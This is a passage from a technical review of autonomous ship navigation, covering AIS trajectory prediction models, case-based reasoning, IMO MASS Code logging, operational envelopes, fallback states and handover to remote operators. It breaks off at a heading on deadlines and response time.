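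Mahipala, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Intention-aware prediction for collaborative collision avoidance in manned-unmanned mixed maritime traffic*, try to account for crewed ships that lack the equipment to collaborate with uncrewed vessels. They extend a collaboration method for uncrewed vessels with a Bayesian network that predicts how the crewed ship will respond. So far they have tested it only in simulation, and the network represents the uncertainty about the human helmsman without removing it.

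### Rules that software can apply

More precise traffic rules could also make other vessels easier to predict. Lercher and colleagues tested two changes. One would rank the duty to give way above the duty to stand on, as many programs already do. The other would extend Rule 18 to encounters with several vessels, so that a ship must fulfil its duties towards the highest-priority vessel first. In a triangle where one of the three ships was fishing, this second change reduced the number of lawful equilibria from 92 to 50 by removing exactly those in which a power-driven ship failed to give way to the fishing vessel.

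Fifty possible outcomes are still many, though a planner could use further criteria to choose among them. The simulation also assumed that officers on crewed ships had learned the new ranking and followed it, and the change would help only if they did. COLREG allows local authorities to issue special rules that take precedence over the general ones, so they could try such a ranking in a port or fjord without first needing worldwide agreement.

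## How the ship uses records of past events

The prior probability that a target vessel will give way has to come from records of earlier encounters. A control system can also use other kinds of record, and each supports different estimates:

| Record | Form in which software can keep it | What it helps estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AIS tracks of past traffic | Groups of similar tracks, maps of traffic density, or a trained neural network | Where vessels on a route usually go, and how fast |
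| Encounters | Both vessels' movements, which one had to give way, who acted and when, and the closest distance | Whether and when a vessel will give way |
| Near misses and accidents | Written reports, or cases that list a situation, an action and an outcome | Which actions tend to fail |
| Local knowledge | Sailing directions, or rules that combine place, wind and tide | Where the water is dangerous, and when |

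The 1,377 Norwegian encounters that Mahipala and colleagues checked by hand belong in the second row. Software can also collect encounters from an AIS archive by finding pairs of ships that came close to each other and then looking for changes of course.

### Matching a vessel to earlier tracks

Murray and Perera (2021), in *Proactive Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Ships*, propose using AIS archives as artificial navigational experience. They argue that officers learn to sort traffic into familiar patterns and to expect a certain continuation from each. Their method imitates this:

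1. A neural network compresses each past track into a list of numbers of fixed length. Similar tracks get similar lists.
2. A clustering algorithm groups the lists that lie close together. Each cluster represents a typical route or way of sailing.
3. Each cluster gets its own prediction model, trained only on the tracks in that cluster.
4. When a new vessel appears, a classifier assigns it to a cluster from its track so far and from fixed data such as its type and length.
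5. The model for that cluster predicts the vessel's path for the next 30 minutes.

Positions predicted 30 minutes ahead had a reported mean error of about 500 metres, 64 percent less than with a single model trained on all the data.

Half an hour is long enough for a ship to act before COLREG restricts it. In the crossing encounter, the ships are 7.1 nautical miles apart 30 minutes before the closest point of approach (CPA). Murray and Perera cite a guide to the rules suggesting that ships in the open sea are free to manoeuvre until they are 5 to 8 miles apart. If own ship turned 10 degrees to starboard at 7.1 miles, the CPA would grow from 0.14 to 0.76 nautical miles. Later, Rule 17 would require it to hold its course. With a typical error of 500 metres (0.27 nautical miles), the prediction cannot establish that the ships would otherwise pass within 260 metres of each other, but such a small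 turn has little downside even if it proves unnecessary.

The method depends on the vessel belonging to one of the clusters. A classifier that assigns probabilities only to known routes will match a vessel to one of them even when the vessel is on an unknown route. In *TrAISformer*, Nguyen and Fablet (2021) note that a significant fraction of AIS tracks fit no predefined route.

### Predicting hours ahead

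TrAISformer, Nguyen and Fablet's model, predicts a vessel's next position without a list of routes. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, and it predicts positions much as those models predict the next word. It divides latitude and longitude into steps of 0.01 degrees, speed into steps of 1 knot and course into steps of 5 degrees. It then calculates a probability for each step of each quantity from the vessel's past positions at ten-minute intervals. The software draws one value of each quantity at random according to these probabilities, adds the result to the track, and repeats the process.

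TrAISformer handles forks in a route better than a model that predicts a single number. If half the vessels turn left at a buoy and half turn right, a model trained to minimise the squared error will predict a path down the middle, which no vessel takes. Sampling repeatedly from TrAISformer produces some paths that turn left and some that turn right.

Nguyen and Fablet tested their path-prediction model on cargo ships and tankers in Danish waters. They sampled 16 predicted paths for each vessel and counted only the one closest to its actual track. The mean error was 0.48 nautical miles after one hour and 1.64 after three. When they instead used the most probable values at every step, the errors were 1.28 and 5.02 nautical miles.

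In *Protocol before progress*, Raisi and Nazarzehi Had (2026) rebuilt TrAISformer and tested it on newer Danish data, using vessels that were absent from the training data. These are the mean errors in kilometres:

| | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrAISformer, best of 16 paths | 1.05 | 2.14 | 3.36 |
| TrAISformer, most probable values | 2.23 | 5.08 | 8.46 |
| Constant course and speed | 3.56 | 9.47 | 16.53 |
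| Constant course and speed with random noise, best of 16 | 2.21 | 5.36 | 9.00 |

A ship can't use the best-of-16 figure as its expected error, because nobody knows which predicted path is most accurate until the vessel has sailed. The last row shows how much this scoring makes a model look better: straight lines with random noise do about as well under it as TrAISformer's single predictions. Nguyen and Fablet defend the scoring with the example of search and rescue, where two helicopters can fly to two possible positions. A planner can likewise consider several predicted paths, but it also needs accurate probabilities for them, and a best-of-16 score doesn't measure that accuracy.

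TrAISformer also learns how individual ships usually move. In tests by Raisi and Nazarzehi Had, its one-hour error fell from 2.11 to as little as 1.82 kilometres when some of the training data were replaced with other tracks of the test vessels. This is a flaw in published accuracy figures, but it could benefit a ship that meets the same ferries every day. The ship's predictions would then be better for regular traffic than for a vessel on its first visit.

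### What else improves the predictions

Information about the waterway helps models predict a vessel's track. Another model, GATransformer, uses the distances to junctions between waterways. In a version rebuilt by Raisi and Nazarzehi Had, removing these distances raised the error by 22 percent in Danish waters and 12 percent off Texas. *NaviAIS* (2026) likewise found that past tracks alone were not enough in structured waterways, and that a model with information about lanes did better over most medium and long horizons. *SKETCH* (2026) reports that standard transformers perform severely worse over long horizons, and tries to model where the vessel is heading overall as well as its next movement.

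Data on nearby vessels, by contrast, gave GATransformer no measurable benefit. This doesn't mean that ships ignore each other, because the data had only one position every ten minutes and the whole crossing encounter takes less than twenty minutes. Models of this kind can estimate which port the target is heading for, but not whether it will turn to avoid own ship.

For collision avoidance, work on shorter horizons is more relevant. Schöller (2026), in *Probabilistic Ship Trajectory Forecasting using Transformer Models on AIS Data*, a manuscript from 2021, predicts 10 minutes ahead in steps of 20 seconds. The model combines a vessel's last 15 positions with a heat map of earlier traffic around it, so it can predict a turn at a bend in the fairway before the vessel starts turning. It also gives a 95 percent interval, which it learns through a "quantile loss". For the upper limit of the interval,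 the loss is

L = 0.975·(y − ŷ) if y > ŷ, and 0.025·(ŷ − y) otherwise

where y is the true coordinate and ŷ the predicted limit. Setting the limit too low costs 39 times as much as setting it too high by the same amount, so the average loss is smallest when only 2.5 percent of true values exceed the limit. The model does this separately for each of the two coordinates. If their errors are independent, the true position lies within both intervals only about 90 percent of the time.

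*AIS-Based Vessel Trajectory Prediction Using Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (Koo, Chang and Kim, 2026) describes a model that stores individual past tracks, rather than clusters, together with what each vessel did next. For a new vessel, the model retrieves the five most similar entries and makes a prediction from each. In the Gulf of Mexico, the best of the five predictions was off by about 200 metres after 10 minutes and 850 metres after 30. The 30-minute error was 47 percent lower than the best competing model's. The data covered only three days and ships of at least 70 metres. None of the six competing models was a simple straight-line prediction, which can be hard to beat in open water.

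Average errors also don't show how bad the worst predictions are. *Hierarchical Two-Stage Framework for Environment-Aware Long-Horizon Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) gives the 95th percentile of its final error as 5.46 kilometres and treats this as a limit on the worst case, although one prediction in twenty has a larger error.

### Flagging unusual behaviour

A model of normal traffic can also detect departures from it. TrAISformer gives a probability for every possible next position, so software can look up the probability of the one the vessel actually took. Three moves in a row with a probability of 0.3 each have a combined probability of 0.027, while three with a probability of 0.01 each have a combined probability of one in a million. The alarm threshold has to depend on the location, since fishing boats on their grounds make improbable moves all day. Nguyen and Fablet suggest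 combining TrAISformer with an anomaly detection module.

Koo and colleagues use prediction error in a similar way. Their software adds a track to the memory only if the existing entries predict it badly, because a bad prediction suggests that the memory contains no similar track.

Most alerts will involve harmless vessels. If one vessel in a thousand behaves dangerously, and the detector flags 90 percent of those and 1 percent of the others, only about one alert in twelve will involve a dangerous vessel. An alert is better evidence that predictions from the archive are unreliable for this vessel than that the vessel is dangerous, so the ship should allow for a wider range of movements.

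The absence of an alert does not prove that the situation is safe either. Suppose the target in the crossing encounter is following a busy eastbound route. Most vessels in the archive had no other vessel in their way and sailed straight on. A detector trained on them will not raise an alert if the target holds its course until it hits own ship, but may raise one if the target turns 40 degrees to give way. To avoid this, the detector has to compare the target with vessels that had to give way in crossing encounters.

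### Retrieving an earlier case

Records can also suggest what own ship should do. In case-based reasoning, software looks for an earlier situation like the present one and adapts its solution. *Retrieval, reuse, revision, and retention in case-based reasoning*, a general review, names the four steps in its title. In the crossing encounter, they could work like this:

1. The software retrieves a case in which a ship turned 60 degrees to starboard 3.9 minutes before the CPA and passed the other vessel at 0.54 nautical miles.
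2. It proposes to reuse the same turn at the same time.
3. It simulates the turn with own ship's capability model. If own ship has the steering fault, the distance comes out at only 0.39 nautical miles, so the software revises the plan and starts the turn 1.4 minutes earlier.
4. It retains the new case, including the fault and the outcome.

The first step requires a measure of similarity. Park, Kim and Benedictos (2008), in *Building of CBR's DB Using Ontology for a Collision Avoidance System*, describe an encounter by the distance to the target, its relative bearing, the CPA and the time to it, the angle of approach and a collision-risk score. They arrange these in a tree that runs from general concepts, such as "crossing", down to particular values. At each level of the tree, the similarity of two cases is

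s = (number of terms they share) / (number of different terms in both cases together)

If two crossings have the same values for four of the six quantities, they share four of eight terms, so s is 0.5 at that level. The formula weights every term equally, although a difference in the time to the CPA may matter much more than a difference in bearing. The description also omits own ship's turn rate, so two encounters can match perfectly even if the ship can barely steer in one of them. *Social Practices* (2022), a paper on modelling human behaviour, gives an everyday example of the same problem, in which a stored case matches the present one except that you were late then and have time to spare now. That difference can call for quite different actions.

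Park and colleagues left validation to future work. The approach is still used, for example in *Large vessel berthing decision based on case-based reasoning* by Ke, Liu and Fang (2026).

A case library also needs good cases, and Liu, Yang and colleagues (2009) proposed in *Case learning in CBR-based agent systems for ship collision avoidance* that they be extracted automatically from the text of maritime affair records. *Case learning for CBR-based collision avoidance systems* (2012) reports experiments in which this method proved useful. But accident reports mainly describe actions that failed. Software that copies the action from the most similar accident would repeat the mistake, so each case must also record how it ended and, where investigators could tell, what would have worked. Developers can also use accident records for testing, as Lee, Namgung and Kim (2025) do in *Development of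 collision-case-based testing scenarios for validating autonomous ship collision-avoidance algorithms*.

### What local sailors know

Some of the most useful experience has never been in a database. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021), Porathe tells a family story about his great-grandfather, who captained a coastal steamer in the 1930s off Islandsberg, an exposed stretch of the Swedish west coast. In a westerly storm, waves rolling in over the shoals met waves reflected off the cliff, and the sea became chaotic. But 40 to 50 metres from the cliff, the two sets of waves cancelled out, leaving smooth water for a captain with enough nerve to sail that close.

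Even if the steamer had carried AIS, its track would show only a ship passing very close to a cliff, because AIS doesn't transmit wave height or the captain's reasons. Nguyen and Fablet also removed all positions within a nautical mile of the coast from their data, so a model's training data would not have included the track. If other captains stayed in port during storms, the archive would show little traffic on those days but would not record their decision.

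Sailing directions preserve some of this knowledge in words. Porathe quotes the British Admiralty's warning about Hustadvika in Norway, where strong winds from south-west to north-west raise steep, breaking seas, especially when the tide is going out. Software could apply this as a rule, but someone would first have to decide what wind speed counts as "strong" for the ship. Porathe notes that larger ships are less affected by such conditions, so some of the old knowledge no longer needs to be kept.

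He also asks where new experience will come from once ships sail without crews. Remote operators may never feel how a hull behaves in heavy seas. He considers storing earlier generations' knowledge in a computerised expert system, but says nobody yet knows whether this can work.

### What the ship has to log

An autonomous ship can record more than AIS does, including the reasons for its actions. Under the IMO's MASS Code, its systems should store data electronically for a set period of at least 30 days. The logs should be detailed enough to restore a complete record of operations, including any automated decision-making. Their stated purpose is to help analyse performance, failures and incidents, and authorities can request them. Data stored on board should be protected during an incident and retrievable afterwards.

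None of the Code's provisions on system design, software or safety management obliges operators to feed these logs back into the ship's models. The Code calls for systems to allow updates and for software to be tested throughout its life, but an operator could follow the logging provisions by keeping everything for 30 days and then deleting it. Retraining also creates extra work, because changing the software calls for re-evaluating the concept of operations, the document that describes the ship's characteristics. The Code is non-mandatory, so even the logging is optional unless a government requires it.

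Thirty days of records is a short period to learn from. A log from July contains no winter storms, and a ship that has one dangerous encounter a year will usually have no record of one in its current log. Operators who want to learn from such events have to save the records separately.

### When similarity justifies confidence

Suppose own ship's software finds 300 earlier encounters like the present one, all of which ended safely. Should this make it more confident? The argument that it should has four premises:

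1. The stored description includes everything that strongly affects the outcome.
2. Situations that are close under this description usually end in similar ways.
3. The stored cases fairly represent what happened, including what went wrong.
4. The conditions that produced those outcomes still hold.

If all four are true, the frequency of an outcome among the similar cases is a reasonable estimate of its probability now. The steering fault shows how the argument fails when the description leaves out something important, but other failures are harder to spot.

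Even if all the premises hold, 300 safe encounters only show, at the 95 percent level, that the risk of a collision is below about 1 percent per encounter. A 1 percent risk would be very high for a ship that has several encounters a day. Narrower clusters make the cases more alike but leave fewer of them. If only 30 of the 300 cases closely match the present one, the upper limit rises to about 10 percent. Koo and colleagues point out that ships mostly cruise steadily and that manoeuvres are rare and varied, so an archive of millions of positions may still contain few examples of the relevant manoeuvre.

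**Changed traffic.** Raisi and Nazarzehi Had trained models on one side of a line of longitude and tested them on the other. In Danish waters, TrAISformer's one-hour error rose to 15 kilometres, five times the error from assuming constant course and speed. Off Texas it reached 24.6 kilometres, further than a 10-knot ship travels in an hour. The errors were large mainly because almost none of the longitude steps in the test appeared in the training data. A smaller model avoided this problem by using positions relative to the vessel, but its error in Danish waters was still almost twice that of the straight-line prediction. The traffic in the Danish test area also differed from the training traffic, with far fewer passenger ships and more fishing vessels.

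Software can easily check whether it has data for a place, and use straight-line prediction where it has none. A new wind farm in familiar waters is harder to handle, because many of the recorded tracks run through the area where the turbines now stand. The ship could detect such a change by comparing its recent predictions with what vessels did.

**Vessels without AIS.** According to Schöller, vessels above 300 gross tonnage, passenger ships, and fishing vessels longer than 15 metres must carry AIS. It is optional for recreational craft, so an area that looks empty on an AIS heat map may contain many small craft, such as kayaks. Schöller's model uses only positions, so it could also take a small boat's track from radar or cameras, but it would then predict the boat's path from the past movements of much larger vessels. Own ship could build a separate archive from its radar tracks, though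 only for waters it has visited.

Records of past events can hide accidents that crews prevented. Suppose an archive contains 1,000 crossings like the one described here. In 900, the give-way vessel turned. In the other 100, it didn't, and the officer on the stand-on vessel moved away in time. If the archive records only that all 1,000 ended without a collision, holding course looks safe for the stand-on vessel every time, even though it would have led to a near miss or a collision in up to 100 cases. Replacing the officer with software that learned from this archive would remove the person whose actions helped keep it free of collisions.

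Engineers can partly correct for this by recording what both vessels did, then simulating what would have happened if the stand-on vessel had held its course. They need other sources for what AIS doesn't show, such as a radio call that settled the encounter. *Collecting and Analyzing Successful Experiences in Difficult Collision Avoidance* notes that near misses and minor accidents are not always reported in detail, and aims to collect navigators' accounts of difficult encounters they handled well. Even these accounts will miss many encounters that officers prevented early. If an officer turns 10 degrees half an hour ahead, as Murray and Perera recommend, the two ships never come close, and a search of the archive for close encounters won't find the encounter.

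## The operational envelope and the fallback states

A ship's capability model may show that a steering fault has cut the ship's turn rate to 0.25 degrees per second. Whether the ship can carry on depends on limits that designers have to set before the voyage. The operational envelope describes what the whole ship system can and cannot do, including which tasks belong to people. A fallback state is a prepared state that the ship enters when it can't stay within the envelope.

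### From cars to ships

The idea of an operational envelope comes from the car industry. SAE J3016, a 2016 standard on automated driving, uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. For a motorway assistant, these might be dry, divided roads and speeds up to 100 kilometres per hour. In 2020, Fjørtoft and Rødseth's *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* adapted the idea to ships under the name "operational envelope", which had come up during work on an international terminology standard.

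Rødseth and colleagues also object that the car industry's term leaves out what people are responsible for, which the operational envelope includes. Carmakers want to remove the driver altogether, but large ships are expensive enough to justify paying a supervisor, and they usually move slowly enough for that person to step in. Sharing the work with people also makes the automation easier to design, because it doesn't have to handle every situation.

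In the MASS Code, an operational design domain applies to a single system or function. A radar tracker's domain, for example, might be limited to waves of up to 3 metres. The operational envelope applies to the whole ship and includes the domains of all relevant systems, the area of operation, the weather limits and the division of tasks between people and systems. In 2020, however, the Japanese classification society ClassNK used "operational design domain" for something close to the envelope.

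### Every task in every state

Rødseth and colleagues define the envelope mathematically. A state is a list of values for everything relevant to the operation, such as wind, traffic density, engine condition and working sensors. The state space O contains all the states that the designers intend the ship system to handle. They build it from use cases, which are general kinds of operation such as a transit through sheltered water. If U₁, U₂ and so on are the sets of states that belong to the use cases, then

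O = U₁ ∪ U₂ ∪ …

For each function j, such as navigation, the designers divide O into regions M_j1, M_j2 and so on. In each region they assign the function's tasks to automation, to a person or to both. The division has to meet two conditions:

- Every state in O lies in some region of every function, so no task is left without anyone responsible.
- No state lies in two regions of the same function, so the assignment is never ambiguous.

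Rules that divide control between the automation and the operator can easily overlap or leave gaps by accident. Suppose one rule gives navigation to the automation in winds below 15 metres per second, and another gives it to the operator in dense traffic. Both rules apply in light wind and dense traffic, and neither applies in strong wind and light traffic.

The formula that Rødseth and colleagues print for the second condition is too weak. It requires that no state lies in all the regions of a function at once, but with three or more regions, two of them could still overlap. The condition they describe in words is

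M_jk ∩ M_jl = ∅ whenever k ≠ l

Software that checked only the printed formula could pass a design in which the automation and the operator were both in charge of steering.

Fjørtoft and Rødseth pair each state with the events that can happen in it, including failures the designers planned for, so a ship with one broken steering pump can still be inside its envelope. They also set aside a region for situations that the automation may be able to solve. If it fails to find a safe solution there, a person has to step in.

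### From Orkanger to Trondheim

Rødseth and colleagues apply their method to an autonomous ship sailing between Orkanger and Trondheim in Norway. The round trip consists of 20 legs and port operations, ten each way, which they generalise into six use cases. The state variables include traffic density, ship speed and water depth under the keel. Some limits, such as a maximum wave height of 2 metres or operation only in daylight, apply throughout a use case.

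The designers then use eight mappings to assign three functions: energy production, cargo handling and navigation. One mapping covers energy production in all six use cases, four cover navigation, and three cover cargo handling, including one for when it is inactive. The operator navigates in port and in dense traffic, which the designers treat as the same task. Control can therefore pass from the automation to the operator partway through a sheltered transit, when traffic becomes dense.

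The purpose of all this is to make approval easier to transfer. Of the six sets of guidelines that Rødseth and colleagues compared, five tied approval to a geographic area, so moving a ship to a new route could mean repeating much of the process. Under their proposal, the owner would only have to show that each use case on the new route lies within one that the authorities have already approved:

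for every new use case U₂ⱼ there is an approved use case U₁ᵢ with U₂ⱼ ⊆ U₁ᵢ

The test compares ranges, so a route with waves of up to 1.5 metres fits a use case that allows 2 metres, provided the other variables fit too. The test is stricter than it needs to be, because a new use case that straddles two approved ones will fail even if every state in it is approved.

The example is a design exercise with three functions, and a real ship would probably need more, according to the paper. The exercise doesn't show how many mappings a complete design would require, or whether an authority would accept the comparison of ranges as proof.

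### The status of the MASS Code

IMO agreed in 2017 to examine how its rules apply to autonomous ships and began the review in 2018. Its Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code at its meeting of 13 to 22 May 2026, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The Code took effect on 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships under SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea, but excludes warships and high-speed cargo craft.

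Governments can try out the voluntary Code during an "experience-building phase" while IMO prepares a binding version, which it plans to adopt by 1 July 2030 and bring into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* records that several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group agreed that 2032 was ambitious but kept the target for adoption.

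The group also ran out of time to design the experience-building phase, and the committee left that task to its next session. That session is scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026, according to the letter of invitation, IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). As of 5 December, governments had a code to try out but no agreed way of reporting what they learned from it.

### Degraded, fallback and unsafe states

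Paragraphs 8.3 to 8.5 of IMO's Code explain what should happen as conditions get worse. Each autonomous or remotely operated system should be able to detect whether it is within its design domain. If a system is outside its domain but the ship can still operate within its envelope, the ship is in a degraded state. If the ship leaves the envelope, it should enter a predefined fallback state. If it goes beyond the fallback state too, contingency plans apply.

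Suppose own ship's steering system has a design domain that requires a turn rate of at least 0.5 degrees per second. The ship's envelope allows 0.2 in open water but requires 0.5 in the approach to a port:

| Situation | State under the Code | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Steering works normally | Normal operation | Continue |
| A pump fails in open water, leaving 0.25 degrees per second | Degraded | Continue, but start turns earlier |
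| The ship can't stay out of the port approach with the same fault | Outside the envelope | Enter a fallback state, such as anchoring |
| The anchor drags and the remaining pump fails | Beyond the fallback state | Follow a contingency plan, such as calling a tug |

Between the second row and the third, the ship leaves its envelope only because it has moved, not because anything else has broken. The software therefore has to compare the ship's condition with the limits further along the route as well as the current ones.

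The Code also defines a system as being in an unsafe state if faults have left it operating outside its envelope without being in a fallback state, or if it exceeds its capabilities in a way that could directly cause an accident. Suppose the pump failed on a straight leg and the capability model still holds the old turn rate of 1 degree per second. When the ship enters the port approach, it is in an unsafe state, but the software does not detect this because it decides whether to fall back using an estimate of the ship's condition that is now wrong.

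That estimate is also uncertain. If the software estimates the turn rate at 0.25 degrees per second with a standard deviation of 0.05, there is a 16 percent chance that the true value is below the open-water limit of 0.2. Paragraphs 8.3 to 8.5 don't specify how likely it must be that the ship is within its envelope. Designers therefore have to choose a margin as well as a limit.

The Code isn't entirely consistent in how it uses "fallback state". Its paragraph on redundancy applies the term to operation at reduced performance, which would include the ship with one working pump. Under the Code's definitions, that ship is only degraded. The difference affects when an alert is needed, because the Code calls for one whenever a ship enters a fallback state.

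### What a ship can fall back to

Under the Code, designers should define in advance how the ship enters and leaves each fallback state, and make the procedure testable. The Code doesn't prescribe particular states. A fallback should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment, and must not itself create an intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback available at any time. The record attached to its safety certificate lists them, along with any order in which the ship should try them.

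Each of the usual candidates depends on some equipment and conditions:

| Fallback | What it needs | When it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Thrusters and a reliable position | In strong wind, or on a ship with one propeller and one rudder |
| Slow down | Engine control and enough steering at low speed | In a cross-current, or with traffic close behind |
| Anchor | Shallow water, suitable seabed and an anchor that works without crew | In a deep fjord or above a cable |
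| Follow a safe track to a waiting area | Propulsion, steering, positioning and collision avoidance | After the loss of any of these |

In an example from Rødseth and colleagues, the fallback is to stop and hold position until the operator takes control. Under the Code, autonomous ships should be able to anchor automatically or by remote control during a fallback. The Semantic Lookout system instead chooses among paths drawn on the current camera image. This is harder to reconcile with a requirement for predefined responses, although one option, holding position, is always the same.

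A fallback is little use if it depends on the equipment whose failure triggered it. If the ship leaves its envelope because its satellite signal is jammed, it can't rely on that signal to hold position. After a complete loss of power, the ship may be able to do nothing but drop anchor, and even that requires a release mechanism with its own power supply. The Code therefore calls for independent layers of protection and for designers to consider events that affect several systems at once.

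Fire is a good test of this independence. If a fire breaks out in a single compartment directly linked to the ship's control, the ship should either stay under control or enter a fallback state. A fire in any other single compartment shouldn't force a fallback. To meet this provision, designers have to know which cables run through which compartments, since a cargo space containing the rudder's control cable may count as linked to the ship's control.

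### When stopping makes things worse

Rødseth and colleagues call a ship's fallback a "minimum risk condition" because a fully safe condition may not exist, for example when the engine has stopped at sea. A car in trouble can often pull over, but a ship without its engine drifts. A 1-knot current would carry it onto rocks 2 nautical miles away in two hours.

A ship that stops as a fallback still has duties to other traffic. Under COLREG, a ship that isn't anchored, moored or aground is "underway", even if it isn't moving. If it stopped by choice and can still manoeuvre, it may have to give way, so collision avoidance must keep running during the fallback.

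The time at which a ship stops can matter as much as whether it stops. Suppose own ship in the crossing encounter needs 0.5 nautical miles and 6 minutes to stop from 10 knots, slowing at a steady rate, and the target holds its course and speed. The closest distances are:

| Own ship's action | Closest distance |
|---|---|
| Carries on at 10 knots | 0.14 nautical miles |
| Starts to stop 6 minutes before the original CPA | 0.40 nautical miles |
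| Starts to stop 3 minutes before it | 0.02 nautical miles |
| Starts a 60-degree turn to starboard 3 minutes before it, with healthy steering | 0.43 nautical miles |

The early stop lets the target pass ahead, but the late stop probably causes a collision, because 0.02 nautical miles is about 35 metres, less than the length of either ship. If own ship had carried on, it would have crossed just ahead of the target. Because it brakes, it is still crossing the target's track when the target arrives. Any stop that begins in the last four minutes leaves no more room than carrying on, and most leave much less.

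A ship that always responded to trouble by stopping could turn a near miss into a collision. The conditions for entering a fallback therefore need to include the surrounding traffic, and the ship may have to turn or hold its course for a few more minutes before slowing down. Designers can prepare all of this in advance, but they have to test the fallback at different moments of an encounter, because a trial in empty water would only confirm that the ship can stop.

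### When the radio link fails

If an uncrewed ship loses its radio link, its remote operator can no longer supervise or control it. Under the Code, a single failure should leave the link at full capacity, and the ship and the remote operations centre should have a pre-agreed order of priority for sending data when capacity drops. If the link can carry position data and alarms but no video, for instance, an operator may still be able to supervise the ship in open water but not steer it into port. The Code also calls for continuous monitoring of the link and for a fallback state "when necessary".

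Fjørtoft and Rødseth describe a ship that falls back if it has lost contact and has also reached a situation in which it needs new instructions. This is more sensible than stopping as soon as the link drops. An immediate stop would leave the ship wherever it lost contact, which in the crossing encounter could be three minutes before the closest approach.

In the formal account, the link to the remote operator is one more state variable. Without the link, nobody can perform the operator's tasks, so designers can either assign those tasks to the automation or leave the states that rely on them out of the envelope. Between Orkanger and Trondheim, a ship that lost the link could continue on its own through sheltered waters in normal traffic. It would have to wait outside the port, and it would have to enter a fallback state if traffic became dense. Situations that the automation might not be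 able to solve would also need their own fallback, because no operator could help.

Under the Code, a ship should notify its operators when it enters a fallback state, but it can't do so while the link is down. Predefined responses help because operators who know the ship's last position, route and lost-link instructions can work out roughly where it is and warn other traffic, whereas a ship that improvised would be harder to find.

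A working link can also be a problem if an intruder controls the remote operations centre. The Code calls for a separate mechanism to cut off a compromised centre. The ship should then enter a fallback state until it can communicate securely with a trustworthy centre, unless someone can take control from another location, possibly on board. Predictability also creates a risk, because an attacker who knows that the ship anchors or stops when it loses the link can jam the link to choose where that happens.

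The machinery must also be able to keep running without the link. A ship whose engine control depended on a server ashore would lose both its propulsion and its operator if the link failed. The shipowner doesn't control the networks. In May 2026, IMO's committee noted several views, including that the Code didn't yet sufficiently reflect connectivity and network governance, and that the subject needed an analysis of network capacity.

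### Conditions that nobody listed

An envelope can include only conditions that its designers thought of, and of these the ship can check only the ones it can measure. Ten variables with five levels each give almost ten million states, and the designers may still have left out a variable that matters. Rødseth and colleagues say that how to ensure completeness is still an open research question, though they expect a standard, structured method to help.

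The steep, breaking seas of Hustadvika depend on the tide as well as the wind. If an envelope limits wind speed and wave height but doesn't mention tide or steepness, a ship could enter those seas with every listed value within its limits. The requirement that every state have someone responsible doesn't help, because it applies only to the listed variables.

Designers can list the conditions they have shown to be safe and have the ship fall back in all others, so they don't need to list every danger. This works well for unusual values of a listed variable. If the limit for waves is 2 metres, the ship falls back in waves of 2.5 metres, whatever caused them. But it doesn't work for a variable missing from the list, because the ship then can't detect that it has left the tested conditions.

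Approving a ship for a specific area offers some protection against variables missing from the envelope, because trials there expose the ship to at least some of the local conditions that nobody wrote down. IMO's version of the envelope includes the geographic area, but Rødseth and colleagues wanted to leave it out so that approvals could carry over to new routes. If the owner could move the ship just by comparing a new route's conditions with the envelope's ranges, Hustadvika might pass. Leaving out the area would therefore remove a safeguard, so the owner should at least have to ask local sailors and run trials on the new route. However, even a fixed area changes over time.

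The ship's own prediction errors can also serve as a limit. In steep seas the hull moves differently from what the motion model predicts, even if no one listed the tide as a variable. Designers could therefore treat the ship as outside its envelope whenever these errors stay well above their expected size. This is probably the best software answer to the objection, but such monitors can raise frequent false alarms, as earlier examples showed, and they detect steep seas only once the ship is in them. They also miss hazards that don't change the ship's motion, such as divers under a flag.

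### How many ships are too many?

Unlike wave height, traffic density has no agreed measure. In its guidance on describing an envelope, IMO gives the example of a limit of "X" ships within six nautical miles, without giving a value for X.

Suppose the designers set X to 10. A circle with a radius of six nautical miles covers 113 square nautical miles, so in open water ten ships have about 11 each. In a straight fjord one nautical mile wide, the water inside the circle covers only about 12 square nautical miles, so the same ten ships have about 1.2 each.

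The designers also have to decide what counts as a ship. Many small craft do not appear in AIS data, and some radar tracks may be wave echoes. Suppose the envelope allows at most ten ships, and the tracker has eight certain targets and six doubtful ones that each have an independent 40 percent chance of being real. The expected number of ships is 10.4, and the autonomous ship has a 46 percent chance of being outside its envelope.

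A vessel count is also a weak measure of danger. In the crossing encounter the count is one, yet the ships are on course to pass within 260 metres of each other, while ten ships moving away would pose almost no risk. The designers could instead count the vessels that will come within half a nautical mile in the next 20 minutes, or calculate how many of own ship's possible courses would keep it clear of all other vessels. These measures suit the limit's purpose better, but they depend on the same tracks and predictions as the collision-avoidance software, so a single error could make both wrong. A simple count is cruder but needs fewer assumptions. A ship could use both kinds of measure and apply whichever limit is stricter.

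Any measure will fluctuate around the limit. If the number of ships keeps changing between 10 and 11, control could pass back and forth between the automation and the operator every few minutes. A lower limit for returning control to the automation, such as seven ships for at least ten minutes, would prevent this.

The ship also needs to act before it reaches the limit, because dense traffic is a bad place to stop. If the ship and the oncoming vessels are all sailing at 10 knots, they close a gap of six nautical miles in 18 minutes. In that time the ship has to slow down, choose another route or get an operator to the controls.

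## When uncertainty makes the ship ask a person to decide

A ship that is heading into dense traffic, or whose software can't predict what another vessel will do, can hand the decision to a person. The case for designing ships this way has four premises:

1. The software can tell when it is too unsure to decide safely.
2. It can tell early enough for someone to step in.
3. The ship can reach a person.
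4. That person will decide better than the software would.

All four have to hold in the same encounter. If each held 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold together only 81 percent of the time.

Dittmann and Blanke (2022), in *Risk mitigation by design of autonomous maritime automation systems*, describe the "periodically unattended machinery space", an arrangement already used on ships in which monitoring and alarms let engineers leave the engine room and work near-normal hours. They want an equivalent for the bridge, and present a design for the GreenHopper, a 12-metre harbour ferry that can call for human help when its software can't handle a situation. Engine alarms usually respond to something a sensor measures directly, such as low oil pressure. The bridge is harder because no sensor measures whether a prediction about another ship is wrong.

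### The deadline and the response time

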